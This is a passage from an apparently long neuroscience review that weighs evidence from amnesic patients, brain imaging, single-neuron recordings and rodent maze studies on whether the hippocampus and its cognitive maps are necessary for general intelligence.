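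The largest group with developmental amnesia shows the same split between intelligence and memory. *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia* (Elward and Vargha-Khadem, 2018) reports on 18 patients whose hippocampi were 28 to 62 per cent smaller than normal. Their mean IQ was 95 and their mean memory quotient was 61. Their literacy, numeracy and working memory (holding information in mind for a short time) did not differ significantly from those of matched controls.

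Jon is the most studied of these patients. He was born at 26 weeks, weighed less than a kilogram and needed a ventilator. Each of his hippocampi is about half the normal size. *Imagining fictitious and future experiences* (Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis, 2010) gives his full-scale IQ as 114, and *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* (Kumaran, Hassabis and colleagues, 2007) gives his verbal IQ as 108. His reading, grammar and vocabulary are normal.

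Elward and Vargha-Khadem describe a patient with hippocampal damage who travels to their London laboratory by underground and takes a lift to the street. One day the lift was out of order and he climbed 171 steps. When he arrived, he said he had taken the lift. Asked how he knew, he answered, "I always take the lift!" He had learned what he usually does but could not remember any of the individual trips.

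According to He and Wu, patients who lose the hippocampus keep the rules they already knew. Children with developmental amnesia also learn the rules of grammar and arithmetic after their injury.

### Learning facts without remembering lessons

Researchers dispute how much of this knowledge is independent of the hippocampus. Duff, Covington and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus*, argue that the hippocampus is necessary for learning facts and word meanings normally. On their account, researchers first asked whether amnesia harms semantic memory as much as episodic memory. After early tests found almost no learning of either kind, researchers began to see any score above zero as proof that semantic memory is independent.

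In an early test, experimenters tried to teach H.M. eight rare words, including "quotidian" and "manumit". Healthy participants needed 7.3 rounds on average to learn them. H.M. had learned none when the experimenters stopped after 20 rounds, and they estimated that he would have needed 335. Years later he could pick out some people who had become famous since his operation, but he knew very little about them. He could recognise a name as famous without knowing whether the person was a man or a woman.

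Duff and colleagues add that even knowledge from before the injury is less detailed than standard tests suggest. Patients asked to list the features of common things, such as a shirt, listed about half as many as other people. H.M. had named pictures normally in tests of up to about 100 items, but other patients, tested on 1,458 pictures, made more errors than healthy people and more often used a general word, such as "bird" for a cardinal.

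In one experiment, patients described abstract figures to a partner, who had to put matching cards in the same order. The patients made up labels such as "siesta man", and over successive rounds their descriptions became shorter as quickly as healthy people's did. They retained this learning six months later. When the partners made up the labels instead, the patients learned little. Duff and colleagues conclude that patients can build on meanings they already have, but struggle to attach an arbitrary new label to something, which learning most words requires.

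Elward and Vargha-Khadem reply that early damage is a different case, because Jon acquired all his knowledge of the world after his injury. They contrast him with P.S., a woman who suffered hippocampal damage at 40 and kept her old vocabulary but did badly on words and famous names that had come into use since. They suggest that the infant brain can reorganise its learning around intact cortex, while the adult brain keeps relying on a damaged system. They also point out that healthy people have an unfair advantage in laboratory tests, since they can remember the learning session itself as well as what it taught.

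The boundary between early and late damage is not sharp. Pauly‐Takacs and Moulin (2025), in *Slowly learned but not forgotten*, cite work that found much the same profile after damage in middle childhood and early adolescence. They also followed a boy, CJ, for five years. According to a classmate, he had been the cleverest child in his class before treatment for brain tumours at 11 left him with shrunken hippocampi and a severe loss of episodic memory. When he was 15, they used three weekly sessions to teach him and his 11-year-old sister what 12 abbreviations stood for.

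CJ needed far more repetition than his sister, but he knew all 12 by the end of the third session. He recalled ten a year later and nine after five years, when his sister recalled three, but he rarely knew where he had learned them. For example, he said he had known NCP (National Car Parks) for nine years, from going to the car park. His sister remembered the sessions even when she had forgotten the answers.

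The result is striking, but the design is weak. The study had only one control, who was four years younger than CJ, and CJ could have come across abbreviations such as VAT elsewhere in the intervening years. His brain had also shrunk overall, so the hippocampus may not account for all his difficulties. Still, his slow but lasting learning agrees with the other reports on developmental amnesia.

The method of teaching matters too. In *Using recognition testing to support semantic learning in developmental amnesia*, Elward, Limond and colleagues (2023) showed short educational videos, six times each, to H, an eight-year-old boy with the condition. After each showing he took either a multiple-choice test or a test with open questions. When they later asked him open questions about all the videos, he answered 76 per cent correctly for the videos followed by multiple-choice tests and 35 per cent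 for the rest. Patients with developmental amnesia are often good at recognising the right answer, and practice at recognition seems to make the answer easier to recall.

Duff and colleagues have a good case on the original question about two kinds of memory, because semantic learning without a healthy hippocampus is slow, and in adults it is very poor. But the lower standard they object to is the right one for deciding whether the hippocampus is necessary for general intelligence. That depends only on whether some other route can bring in enough knowledge to support wide-ranging thought. In Jon's case another route apparently did, helped by the repetition in school, newspapers and television.

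### Daily life, navigation and new combinations

People with developmental amnesia have daily difficulties because they rely on this slower route. As children they lose their belongings, fail to deliver messages and forget birthday parties. According to Elward and colleagues, they depend on family and teachers more than their peers do, fall behind at school, and tend to take up vocational training whatever their interests and abilities. Jon works as a gardener's assistant. People whose hippocampus is damaged in adulthood can lose careers they already had. One patient in the study by Kumaran and colleagues had to give up his PhD when he fell ill, despite a verbal IQ of 116.

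Relationships can suffer too, but the effect varies between patients. Davidson and colleagues found that K.C. had made no new close friends in the three decades since his accident. H.C., a 23-year-old woman who probably lost hippocampal tissue because of a lack of oxygen when she was one week old, had finished ordinary high school and a year of college. She had a normal number of close relationships and was engaged to be married.

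As the cognitive map theory predicts, the patients navigate poorly. Jon cannot find his way reliably, and children with the condition get lost in new surroundings. But slow learning may work for navigation too. *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory* notes that H.M. did poorly on tests of spatial memory but formed a map of his own house by walking through it every day.

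Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the difficulty extends beyond space. Four patients, including Jon, had to predict sun or rain from two shapes on a screen. A triangle or a square appeared on the left or right, with a star or an ellipse in the centre. A triangle meant sun on the left and rain on the right, whatever the central shape. With a square, the side was irrelevant, and a central star meant sun and an ellipse meant rain. Someone who learned only that "left means sun" would be right on every triangle screen and half of the square screens, or 75 per cent overall. To score higher, the patients had to learn combinations.

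Over as many as 350 screens with feedback, the four patients did worse than six healthy people of similar age, education and IQ. They did about equally badly on the triangles, where the combination involved a place, and on the squares, where it did not. In the only study that had directly compared the two kinds of combination in rats, hippocampal damage impaired only the spatial kind. The group of patients was small, but the result supports Eichenbaum's view that the hippocampus deals with relations in general. It also shows that someone with a normal IQ may have trouble with a puzzle of eight pictures.

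Other kinds of flexible reasoning survive. H.C. and an adult patient, D.A., both completed all six categories of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the examiner changes the sorting rule without warning and the person must work out the new one from being told "right" or "wrong". Sorting the cards requires only keeping the current rule in mind, whereas the forecasting task requires storing several similar-looking combinations and keeping them apart over many screens. Even short tasks can be difficult for these patients when they require this kind of record. The 18 patients in the self-ordered working memory study, whose hippocampi were on average 35 per cent smaller than normal, did worse than healthy people although all had IQs in the normal range.

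### Imagining scenes

Planning often involves picturing a situation that has not happened, and findings conflict on whether people with hippocampal damage can do this. In an earlier experiment that Maguire and colleagues review, five men with hippocampal damage acquired in adulthood described imaginary scenes, such as lying on a beach in a tropical bay. As a group, they scored well below ten healthy men, and they reported that the scenes came in fragments that did not fit together in space. But one of the five, K.N., scored among the best of the healthy men, even though both his hippocampi had lost nearly half their volume.

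Maguire and colleagues gave Jon the same test. The table compares his scores with those of two healthy men and a patient whose hippocampus was damaged in adulthood, all similar to him in age and IQ.

| Participant | Richness of the scene (0 to 60) | Spatial coherence (−6 to +6) |
|---|---|---|
| Jon | 42.8 | 3.1 |
| Two healthy men (mean) | 47.8 | 3.75 |
| Patient with adult damage | 20.3 | −1.3 |

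Jon's scores did not differ significantly from the healthy group's, but he may have reached them in another way. He said he has to work at a scene, starting from one point and filling in the details, and does this only when he has no other way to deal with a situation. K.N. said scenes come to him "in one shot". Brain scans had shown activity in what remained of both men's hippocampi, and Maguire and colleagues suspect that this tissue was enough for the task.

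Patient H.C. had difficulty imagining her future when prompted with a single word, but not when the prompt was detailed or showed an everyday scene. Another patient, K.C., could not imagine personal events at all. Healthy people tend to remember a photograph as showing more of the surroundings than it did. *Attenuated Boundary Extension Produces a Paradoxical Memory Advantage in Amnesic Patients* reports that seven patients with hippocampal damage made this mistake less, so they remembered the pictures more accurately in that respect. Their mean IQ was 105, so whatever the hippocampus adds to imagination, they did not need it to score normally on an IQ test.

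### How much tissue was left

Almost every patient in these studies had some of their hippocampus left, which may have supported their reasoning. However, Duff and colleagues mention an estimate that a hippocampus about 40 per cent below normal volume has probably lost nearly all its neurons. The remaining volume would be mostly support cells and fibres, which scans also measure. On this estimate, Jon would have almost no working hippocampus.

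Jon's brain scans make that hard to believe. He remembers a few events from his life, and recalling them produced more activity in his hippocampus than thinking about events he merely knew had happened. Volume is also an uncertain guide when little of it has been lost. The six amnesic men in *Deciding what is possible and impossible following hippocampal damage in humans* had hippocampi only about a fifth smaller than normal. In *When the brain, but not the person, remembers*, Elward, Rugg and Vargha-Khadem (2021) remeasured the hippocampus of one man with developmental amnesia and found it was just 14 per cent smaller than normal.

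K.C. lost almost all of his hippocampus in adulthood, while Jon lost only part of his early in life. None of these patients both lacked a hippocampus from birth and had normal intelligence, so their cases don't settle whether a person could become intelligent without one. Experiments on mice born without a hippocampus can come closer to testing this.

Damage outside the hippocampus is another complication. Dzieciol, Bachevalier and colleagues (2017) point out in *Hippocampal and diencephalic pathology in developmental amnesia* that a lack of oxygen also puts at risk the thalamus and the mammillary bodies, deeper structures that form a network with the hippocampus. Some of the patients' memory problems may therefore come from damage to these structures. This would further weaken the organ reading, because intelligence would have withstood damage to more of the circuit.

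The other main objection is that the young brain compensates. Elward, Rugg and Vargha-Khadem found a possible mechanism. Five men with developmental amnesia and 18 healthy people saw words on top of scenes or scrambled images. Later, in a scanner, they saw the words alone. Words that had appeared with scenes reactivated scene-processing areas of the cortex as strongly in the patients as in the healthy group, although the patients were much worse at saying what the picture had been. Partial traces like these may be enough to build up general knowledge, and the cortex may store some of it. But compensation in childhood cannot explain H.M. or K.C., whose brains had matured before the damage.

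### What an IQ score leaves out

The gap between intelligence and memory scores appears in almost every patient. Both scores average 100 in the population, but the patients took different editions of the tests, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Patient or group | Time of damage | IQ | General memory score |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.M. | Age 27 | 112 | 67 |
| D.C. | Adulthood | 122 | 70 |
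| K.C. | Adulthood | 88, later 99 | 61 |
| D.A. | Adulthood | 117 | 74 |
| H.C. | First week of life | 106 | 49 |
| H | Birth | 116 | 80 |
| 18 patients with developmental amnesia (mean) | Mostly around birth | 95 | 61 |

Few patients have an IQ score from before the damage, as H.M. did, so a patient who scores 95 might have scored 105 without it. Some groups do score lower. Three adults in *Empathy in Hippocampal Amnesia* had IQs of 84, 94 and 98. The evidence is therefore compatible with a modest loss of intelligence, but not with the collapse one would expect if reasoning depended on the hippocampus.

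Most of an IQ test, like a typical *gf* item, requires little storage of new events. The vocabulary questions draw on long-term learning, but H.M. had learned the words he was tested on before his operation. Jon learned his after his injury, but over years, and the test doesn't measure how many repetitions he needed. No part of the test measures whether someone can still do what a teacher showed them a few days earlier.

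At eight, the boy H had an IQ of 116. He scored 121 on the visual puzzles, the part of the test closest to measuring fluid intelligence, and 126 for reading comprehension. But he scored 54 for delayed recall of spoken material, could not follow his teacher's instructions and was falling behind his classmates. In *Beyond the hippocampus*, Rocha-Reza, Larrayoz-Iribarren and Fernández-Jiménez (2026) describe an eight-year-old girl with epilepsy, damage to the inner part of both temporal lobes and very poor memory, whose school results are nevertheless outstanding. They attribute this to her habit of persistently repeating things and her intact working memory. Their brief report gives no hippocampal volume, so it is unclear how much hippocampal tissue she has.

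These patients are good evidence that people with severe hippocampal damage can reason normally, and so have general intelligence in the psychologist's sense, even if hippocampal maps turn out to be related to fluid intelligence in healthy people. In the broader sense, which includes learning to deal with unfamiliar kinds of task, their abilities are much more limited, particularly when the damage came in adulthood. But all of them could still keep a problem in mind long enough to work on it, and many could learn slowly through repetition. No patient has shown what human intelligence would be like with neither ability.

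## Brain scans and recordings linking hippocampal maps to reasoning

People with damaged hippocampi can score normally on reasoning tests. Most of the evidence that reasoning nevertheless involves the hippocampus comes from recordings and scans of undamaged brains. Researchers have often found that the hippocampal system produces the kind of activity that normally represents places, even when animals and people do tasks that don't require finding their way. This activity can't show that the hippocampal system is necessary for reasoning, but it can show what kinds of things the system maps. One study has also tested whether people with clearer maps reason better.

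### Rats that steered a sound

Aronov, Nevers and Tank (2017), in *Mapping of a non-spatial dimension by the hippocampal/entorhinal circuit*, trained rats to hold down a joystick that raised the pitch of a tone from 2 kilohertz. A rat earned water by letting go while the tone was between 15 and 22 kilohertz. The pitch rose faster on some trials than on others, so a rat could not succeed by waiting for a fixed time. The nine rats let go in the target range on about 71 per cent of trials.

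During the task, 40 per cent of 2,208 cells in CA1 and 51 per cent of 1,164 cells in the medial entorhinal cortex changed their firing consistently. Some fired whenever the tone passed a certain pitch, on both fast and slow trials, much as a place cell fires whenever a rat passes a certain spot. The experimenters also identified place cells and grid cells by recording from rats as they searched a box for food. About a quarter of the place cells and a third of the grid cells also changed their firing during the sound task.

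The cells' responses depended on more than sound. During the task, 31 per cent of 295 CA1 cells responded to the rising tones, but only 1.7 per cent of the same cells responded when the rats heard the tones outside the task. In two other rats, which got a reward after each tone without having to do anything, about 20 per cent of cells responded. Aronov and colleagues suggest that the hippocampal system can map any continuous quantity that matters to the animal, with place as the most familiar example. This agrees with Eichenbaum's view that the hippocampus organises relations in general.

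The review *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?* is more sceptical. It notes that only 5.5 per cent of the CA1 cells were tied to a particular pitch, while the other participating cells fired more broadly or before or after the rise. It also finds that hippocampal cells appear to respond to simple sounds in studies that ignore where the animal is. Aronov and colleagues had partly anticipated this worry. Their first rats sometimes moved their heads while pushing the joystick, so they rebuilt the apparatus to make later rats keep their noses in a hole. But pitch may not be purely non-spatial. According to *Brain Bases for Navigating Acoustic Features*, people implicitly associate higher notes with higher places, which could explain the overlap between the codes for pitch and place.

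Aronov and colleagues also concede that the rats did not need a map of pitch. A rat could have learned to let go at one particular sound, and animals can learn tasks of that kind without a hippocampus. The experiment therefore shows that the hippocampus maps a non-spatial quantity even when a simpler method would have sufficed. It is weaker evidence about the grid code, because grid cells typically fired at no more than three points in the sound task, too few to test whether their responses to pitch matched a line through their lattice.

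### A hexagonal signal for birds

Researchers can rarely put electrodes in a human brain, so most human studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen. fMRI cannot pick out single grid cells, but it may detect their combined effect. In 2016, Constantinescu and colleagues looked for this effect in people who were thinking about birds.

*Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space* describes the task, which used pictures of birds that varied in neck and leg length. Every possible bird was therefore a point on a plane, and a bird that gradually changed shape moved across the plane in some direction. Participants learned that certain birds went with certain Christmas symbols. In the scanner they watched a bird change for one second, imagined it changing in the same way for four more, and then chose a symbol. During the task, a hexagonal signal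 appeared in much the same brain regions as during spatial navigation, and it was consistent between sessions more than a week apart.

The signal is possible because neighbouring grid cells have lattices that point the same way. A triangular lattice has axes 60 degrees apart, so if the cells' combined activity is slightly higher when a person moves along an axis than between axes, it should rise and fall six times as the person's direction goes through a full circle. It is still unclear why moving along an axis would make a difference. Some grid cells also respond to head direction, most strongly to directions that match the axes, which may be the reason. Another possibility is that grid cells respond less when a person crosses their firing fields repeatedly, which would happen more often along an axis.

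Kransberg, Bråthen and colleagues (2026), in *Failure to detect entorhinal grid-like signals in a passive navigation human fMRI study*, explain the standard way to compute the signal:

1. Divide the scan into two halves.
2. In the first half, fit the activity of each voxel (a small cube of brain tissue) with sin(6φ) and cos(6φ), where φ is the direction of movement. The fit gives two weights, β₁ and β₂.
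3. Calculate each voxel's grid orientation, arctan(β₁/β₂)/6, and its strength, √(β₁² + β₂²). Average the orientations over the entorhinal cortex, giving stronger voxels more weight, to get a single orientation φ̄.
4. In the second half, test whether activity follows cos[6(φ − φ̄)]. If it does, the result counts as a grid-like signal.

Suppose both weights average 1. The orientation is then 45/6 = 7.5 degrees, and activity in the second half of the scan should be higher for movement at 7.5 degrees and every 60 degrees after that. For a movement at 70 degrees the predicted value is cos(6 × 62.5°), or 0.97, close to the maximum of 1. For a movement at 40 degrees it is −0.97. Random noise would also produce some orientation in the first half, but that orientation should not predict activity in the second half. As a further check, researchers repeat the calculation with 5 or 7 in place of 6, which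 should reveal no effect.

### Positive results and failed replications

Researchers have since reported similar signals for many kinds of material. *The hearing hippocampus* lists social hierarchies, imagined odours and the meanings of written words, but notes that most of these studies detect grid cells only indirectly, through the hexagonal signal. In *Spatially periodic computation in the entorhinal-hippocampal circuit during navigation*, Zhang and colleagues found the hexagonal signal in the entorhinal cortex when people altered unfamiliar objects to match a prototype. They also found a hippocampal pattern that repeated three times per circle instead of six, and participants' performance varied with direction in the same threefold pattern.

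Other attempts to find a grid-like signal have failed. Kransberg and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and scanned 110 people aged 18 to 78 while a virtual camera moved them around a room and they tried to remember the locations of seven objects. The entorhinal cortex showed no significant grid-like signal, even in the younger participants. This held regardless of how well participants remembered the objects and across various ways of processing the data. The same Oslo group had reported a failure with 64 adults a year earlier, in *Failure to replicate detection of grid‐cell like representations in human fMRI*, but that is unlikely to be independent evidence.

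Kransberg and colleagues suspect that their participants needed to steer for themselves, since passive transport disrupts grid cells in rodents. That may be right, but it does not explain every failure to find a grid-like signal. In *Entorhinal grid-like codes and time-locked network dynamics track others navigating through space*, 45 people retraced paths they had watched someone else take. The entorhinal cortex showed no significant grid-like signal during the retracing, even though participants were in control, but the signal did appear when they tracked the other person. *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space* likewise reports a pattern that was not hexagonal for a space of vowels.

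Even a reliable signal would be hard to interpret. According to *Are Grid-Like Representations a Component of All Perception and Cognition?*, fMRI measures neural firing only indirectly, and the tasks involve so few features that nobody knows whether the results apply to less restricted thinking. The birds in Constantinescu's study differed in two ways, which suits a flat map, but most problems that people reason about don't have just two clear dimensions.

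The signal also appears well outside the hippocampal formation. Ma and Kragel (2026), in *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system*, found it in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes, as people followed emotions that changed in pleasantness and intensity. It appeared whether faces or phrases conveyed the emotions. If these signals do come from grid-like cells, H.M.'s case is weaker evidence against the cell-code reading than it seemed, because his frontal cortex might have carried such a code after he lost his entorhinal cortex.

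In *A parietal grid-like code rotates with cognitive maps but lags rapid behavioral transfer*, people learned where to move a shield and then had to apply what they knew to a rotated version of the task. A grid-like signal in the right parietal cortex also rotated, but it lagged behind the participants' behaviour, so its rotation was not what enabled them to adapt so fast.

### Neurons during inference

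In *How to build a cognitive map*, Whittington, McCaffary and colleagues (2022) explain why a map might help with reasoning. If each item has only a label and a list of neighbours, relating two distant items requires a search from neighbour to neighbour. Coordinates make the search unnecessary, because subtracting one item's coordinates from the other's gives the relation directly. A walker who takes one step north, east, south and west returns to the start, and family relations have similar rules. A girl who goes from her parent to that parent's sibling and then to the sibling's niece can arrive back at herself. Someone who knows the rule can apply it to a family they have never met. Whittington and colleagues speculate that the same principle could extend to language, logic and mathematics.

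Recordings from people have come closest to testing this idea. In *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*, Courellis, Minxha and colleagues (2024) recorded single neurons in neurosurgical patients learning which button to press for each of several pictures. The right answers depended on a hidden context, which changed without warning and reversed them all. A patient who understood this could infer from one mistake that the other answers had changed too.

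Courellis and colleagues recorded from the hippocampus, the amygdala, the medial frontal cortex and the ventral temporal cortex. Only the hippocampus represented several features of the task at once in an abstract format, and only after the patients had learned to make the inference. "Abstract" here means that the change in activity from one context to the other is about the same whichever picture is on the screen. A downstream brain area that had learned to tell the contexts apart with some pictures could therefore do so with the rest. The results were much the same whether patients learned the rule by trial and error or the experimenters told them.

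In *Neuronal Computation Underlying Inferential Reasoning in Humans and Mice*, people and mice heard a sound and had to infer what it predicted from what they had learned about a visual cue paired with it. In people, the hippocampal signal was stronger when they inferred correctly than when they did not, and in mice the firing of CA1 cells differed in the same way.

These experiments support the format reading better than the studies of pitch or birds do, because the representation appeared together with a reasoning ability. But they don't show whether the representation produced the ability. A patient who has grasped the rule will think about the task differently, and the hippocampus may only reflect that change. Finding out would require disrupting the hippocampus and checking whether the inference fails.

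### Fluid intelligence and a map of six objects

These studies all test whether the hippocampus holds a map while people reason. Tenderra and Theves (2025), in *Human intelligence relates to neural measures of cognitive map formation*, asked whether people with clearer maps are better at reasoning in general. They measured fluid intelligence in 179 healthy adults, with an average age of 26, using a standard German test made up of verbal, numerical and figural problems.

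On another day the participants explored a circular virtual arena and learned the locations of six objects. On each trial they walked to where they thought one object belonged, and then the object appeared in its correct location. The next trial began somewhere else in the arena, so nobody walked straight from one object to another. Anyone who knew the distances between objects had worked them out from locations learned one at a time. A participant could instead have remembered each object separately, for example by its direction from a landmark, without working out those distances.

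Before and after this training, participants lay in a scanner and looked at pictures of the objects. For each pair of objects, Tenderra and Theves measured how much the similarity between the two patterns of hippocampal activity changed from the first scan to the second. If the hippocampus had formed a map, objects close together in the arena should now evoke more similar patterns. They measured the strength of each person's map by how well these changes matched the distances between the objects.

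People with higher *gf* had stronger maps in the right hippocampus (r = 0.17, p = 0.021, in the 149 people with usable data). The correlation was 0.20 after Tenderra and Theves controlled for how accurately each person had learned the locations, so the link did not simply reflect better memory for the objects.

Tenderra and Theves also split the participants by *gf* and compared the top and bottom thirds. They detected a map in the right hippocampus of the top third but not the bottom third. They then tested how well the similarities in each person's hippocampal activity would fit on any flat surface. Four objects on a floor can't all be equally far from one another, for example, so someone whose hippocampus treated them that way would not have a flat map. The bottom third's activity fitted a flat layout less well, and so did their ratings of the distances between pairs of objects, although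 those ratings were not random. Tenderra and Theves suggest that these people may have learned the locations one by one without fitting them together.

As a control, the participants looked at everyday items in the scanner and said which ones they had seen earlier that day. The right hippocampus responded more to old items than to new ones, but the strength of this response did not correlate significantly with *gf* (r = 0.07, p = 0.183). Tenderra and Theves conclude that *gf* is related to how the hippocampus connects things, not to its memory for single items.

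### How much r = 0.17 can show

Squaring the correlation of 0.17 gives 0.029, so map strength, as measured, accounts for about 3 per cent of the differences in *gf*. On a scale like IQ, with a standard deviation of 15 points, someone whose map is one standard deviation stronger than average would on average score about 2.6 points higher.

The estimate is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.32 for the 149 people. Tenderra and Theves used one-sided tests throughout, which check only for the positive correlation they had predicted. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value to 0.042. That is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but above the threshold of 0.025 that allows for testing the two hemispheres separately. The claim that the link is specific to maps depends on the difference between 0.17 and 0.07, which only just reached significance (p = 0.047,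 also one-sided). However, noise in brain scans weakens correlations, so the true relationship could be stronger than 3 per cent suggests.

Even a much larger correlation would not show that *gf* requires a map. Good reasoning may produce better maps, because good reasoners notice how the objects are arranged. Attention during training could also improve both. Tenderra and Theves say that their design does not allow causal conclusions and that they have tested only healthy adults, recruited mostly near their institute. All the participants had finished high school.

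The results from the bottom third count against a strong claim of necessity. These 58 people had no detectable hippocampal map of the arena, yet they were healthy adults who could solve some of the problems on an intelligence test. The scanner could have missed a faint map, but if fluid reasoning depended on such maps, it would be surprising for a whole group of ordinary reasoners to show no trace of one.

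Tenderra and Theves also found a similar map in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, and its strength correlated with *gf* at r = 0.19. They leave open whether this area copies the map from the hippocampus or computes its own.

### The frontoparietal account of *g*

Before this study, most brain research on intelligence focused on the frontal and parietal lobes. The "parieto-frontal integration theory" holds that general intelligence depends on how well the brain combines several kinds of processing, such as working memory, across those areas. The hippocampus is not central to this theory.

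Lesion studies provide some of the strongest evidence for this theory because they show what happens when a brain area no longer works. In *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping*, Gläscher and colleagues (2010) used many tests to derive a *g* score for each of 241 patients with damage limited to particular parts of the brain. For each voxel, they compared the *g* scores of patients with damage there to those of patients without it. Low *g* was associated with damage to a fairly small network of frontal and parietal areas and the connections between them. Ralph Adolphs, one of the researchers, said in a Caltech statement that general intelligence might have turned out not to depend on specific areas at all.

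This is better evidence about whether the hippocampus is necessary than any correlation in healthy people, at least for adult humans, but it does not quite rule out a role for the hippocampus. Lesion mapping can detect an area's importance only if enough patients have damage there, and damage from a stroke or a tumour is often on one side of the brain. One healthy hippocampus may be enough, as it was for one of Scoville and Milner's patients, so lesion mapping could fail to detect the hippocampus's importance even for memory, which certainly needs it.

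The two accounts can both be true. The frontal and parietal areas are closely connected with the hippocampus, and Tenderra and Theves suggest that the hippocampus could work with specialised regions to supply a general factor across many tasks. But the evidence for the frontoparietal network's role is much stronger, because damage to that network lowers *g*, while people with severe damage to both hippocampi usually have IQs in the normal range.

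### Who reads the map?

Guest and Martin (2025), in *Are Neurocognitive Representations ‘Small Cakes’?*, object to how researchers use the idea of a cognitive map. Their title comes from the philosopher Fred Dretske's remark that a recipe for a cake can't include a cake, however small, among its ingredients. A paper map guides a walker only because someone made it and someone can read it, and both take intelligence. A theory that explains navigation or reasoning by a map in the hippocampus therefore has to explain what reads the map. A reader intelligent enough to use it would need an explanation too, and so on without end.

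Guest and Martin also object that the word "map" often only renames what it is meant to explain. Researchers sometimes use "cognitive map" to mean the ability to navigate, and sometimes to mean whatever the hippocampus contains. Neither use specifies a computation. In their view, place cells don't supply the missing mechanism, because the cells' firing also needs an explanation.

They are especially critical of conclusions drawn from correlations between brain activity and the layout of a task. The temperature and dampness of a brick in an outside wall correlate with the weather, but nobody would say that the brick represents the weather. Similarly, if patterns in the hippocampus match the distances in an arena, a scientist can read those distances from the patterns, but the match doesn't show whether the rest of the brain does. Tenderra and Theves's measure, a correlation between two sets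 of similarities, is the kind of evidence they criticize.

This is a good objection to treating the hexagonal signal as an explanation of thought, but it has less force against models that specify how the map works. Vector-HaSH and He and Wu's machine use the map through fixed connections and simple matching, so neither needs an intelligent reader. Nalluru, Glitz and colleagues (2026), in *The hippocampus as a generative model*, also try to offer more than a metaphor. They propose that the hippocampus infers the hidden causes of sensory input, such as rain from a wet pavement, and then generates new examples from them, which the brain can use to plan and to train itself. They derive testable predictions, for instance that silencing CA3 at certain moments should impair short-term planning.

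Guest and Martin's point applies more directly to general intelligence. A map with a mechanical reader, such as the rule table in Piccinini's proofs, can store and retrieve relations without a regress, but this does not explain the ability to find new rules. Even if every general intelligence contained a map, we would still not know what made it intelligent.

### Normal IQ without a normal hippocampus

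The correlation between hippocampal maps and *gf* seems to conflict with the normal IQs of H.M., K.C. and people with developmental amnesia. A small effect could reconcile them. If map strength did affect *gf*, and the relationship in healthy people held at the extremes, a person two standard deviations below average in map strength would lose about five points. Nobody would notice a loss of that size without an IQ score from before the injury. H.M. had such a score, but ordinary variation between tests could still hide the loss.

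A better explanation is that the two kinds of task make different demands. Participants in Tenderra and Theves's study learned the six locations on separate trials, so they had to relate them from memory. In a typical *gf* problem, the frontal and parietal areas could relate the parts while the person looks at them. People who are good at relating things would then do well on the test and also tend to connect what they learn in the arena, leaving a clearer map in the hippocampus. Hippocampal damage would remove the map but not the skill that normally produces it. This account fits the similar correlation in the prefrontal cortex and the trouble Kumaran's patients had with the forecasting task despite their normal IQs.

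Someone who thinks that *gf* needs hippocampal maps could reply that patients with some working hippocampus, such as Jon, still have these maps. Scanning these patients while they learned the locations of six objects would test this directly. If their *gf* was normal and neither the hippocampus nor the prefrontal cortex held a map of the arena, the correlation in healthy people could not mean that fluid reasoning depends on such a map.

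## Mice and rats without a hippocampus

Researchers can do experiments on rodents that they can't do on human patients. They can destroy the hippocampus in an adult rat, switch part of it off for a few seconds, or breed mice that never grow one. Rodents can't take IQ tests, so researchers test abilities that general intelligence draws on, such as learning quickly, remembering, and applying old knowledge to a new problem. They do this almost entirely with mazes.

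### The hidden platform

Richard Morris and three colleagues, one of them John O'Keefe, published the classic experiment in 1982. A rat swims in a pool of cloudy water, and the only way out is a small platform just below the surface, where the rat can't see it. The rat starts from different sides on different trials, so no fixed series of movements leads to the platform. It has to learn where the platform lies relative to things it can see in the room.

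Normal rats soon swam almost straight to the platform, and so did rats that had lost only some of the cortex above the hippocampus. Rats without a hippocampus took much longer. When the experimenters removed the platform, the other rats kept searching the spot where it had been, but the rats without a hippocampus searched there no more than elsewhere. These rats had little trouble reaching a platform they could see, so they could swim and wanted to get out of the water.

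With suitable training, rats with hippocampal damage can learn more than fixed routes. In 1999 Day and colleagues trained such rats with a large platform that they shrank step by step. The rats learned to go to one small place in the pool, but they had difficulty when the platform moved and they had to learn a new place.

It also matters which part of the hippocampus an experimenter removes. In *From Rapid Place Learning to Behavioral Performance*, Bast, Wilson and colleagues (2009) argue that the intermediate hippocampus, the stretch between its two ends, plays a key role in using newly learned places.

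### Slow learning, fast learning and the choice of strategy

The HexMaze, which measures 9 metres by 5, lets experimenters separate slow learning from fast learning. Rats learn its layout over many sessions, and once they know it they can learn a new goal location in a single session. In *Hippocampal Independent Complex Spatial Learning in a Large-Scale Maze* (Wijnen et al., 2026), rats whose hippocampus had been destroyed or silenced with drugs could still find their way and gradually learn the layout, but they could not learn a new goal in one session. Rats that had already learned the new goal could find it without the hippocampus within 48 hours.

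O'Keefe and Nadel also credited the hippocampus with learning from a single exposure, so that part of the result fits their theory. But they placed the map in the hippocampus, and Wijnen's rats built and kept usable knowledge of the maze without one. The published summary gives no figures and describes navigation and slow learning as "largely" independent of the hippocampus, so some impairment may remain.

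Whether a rat needs its hippocampus depends on more than speed. In *Navigational strategy dictates hippocampal representation of space in an everyday memory task*, Gobbo, Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues (2026) hid food each day in one of six wells of sand. A rat found the food, and 90 minutes later it had to go back to the same well. In one version of the task, the rats started from several different sides of the arena, so they had to remember the well's place in the room. In the other, they started from the same box throughout a session, so they only had to remember a direction from it.

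The rats did well on both versions, with a median time to the correct well of 7.9 seconds in the first and 8.8 in the second. When curtains hid the room, rats trained on the first version fell to chance, while rats trained on the second did as well as before. The experimenters then used light to switch off cells in the upper part of CA1 just before the rats set out. This caused errors in rats that relied on the room but not in rats that relied on a direction. The memory was equally new in both cases, so the difference came from how the rat had stored the location. The experiment doesn't show that rats could form the second kind of memory without a hippocampus, because the experimenters silenced only part of it, and only while the rat was choosing.

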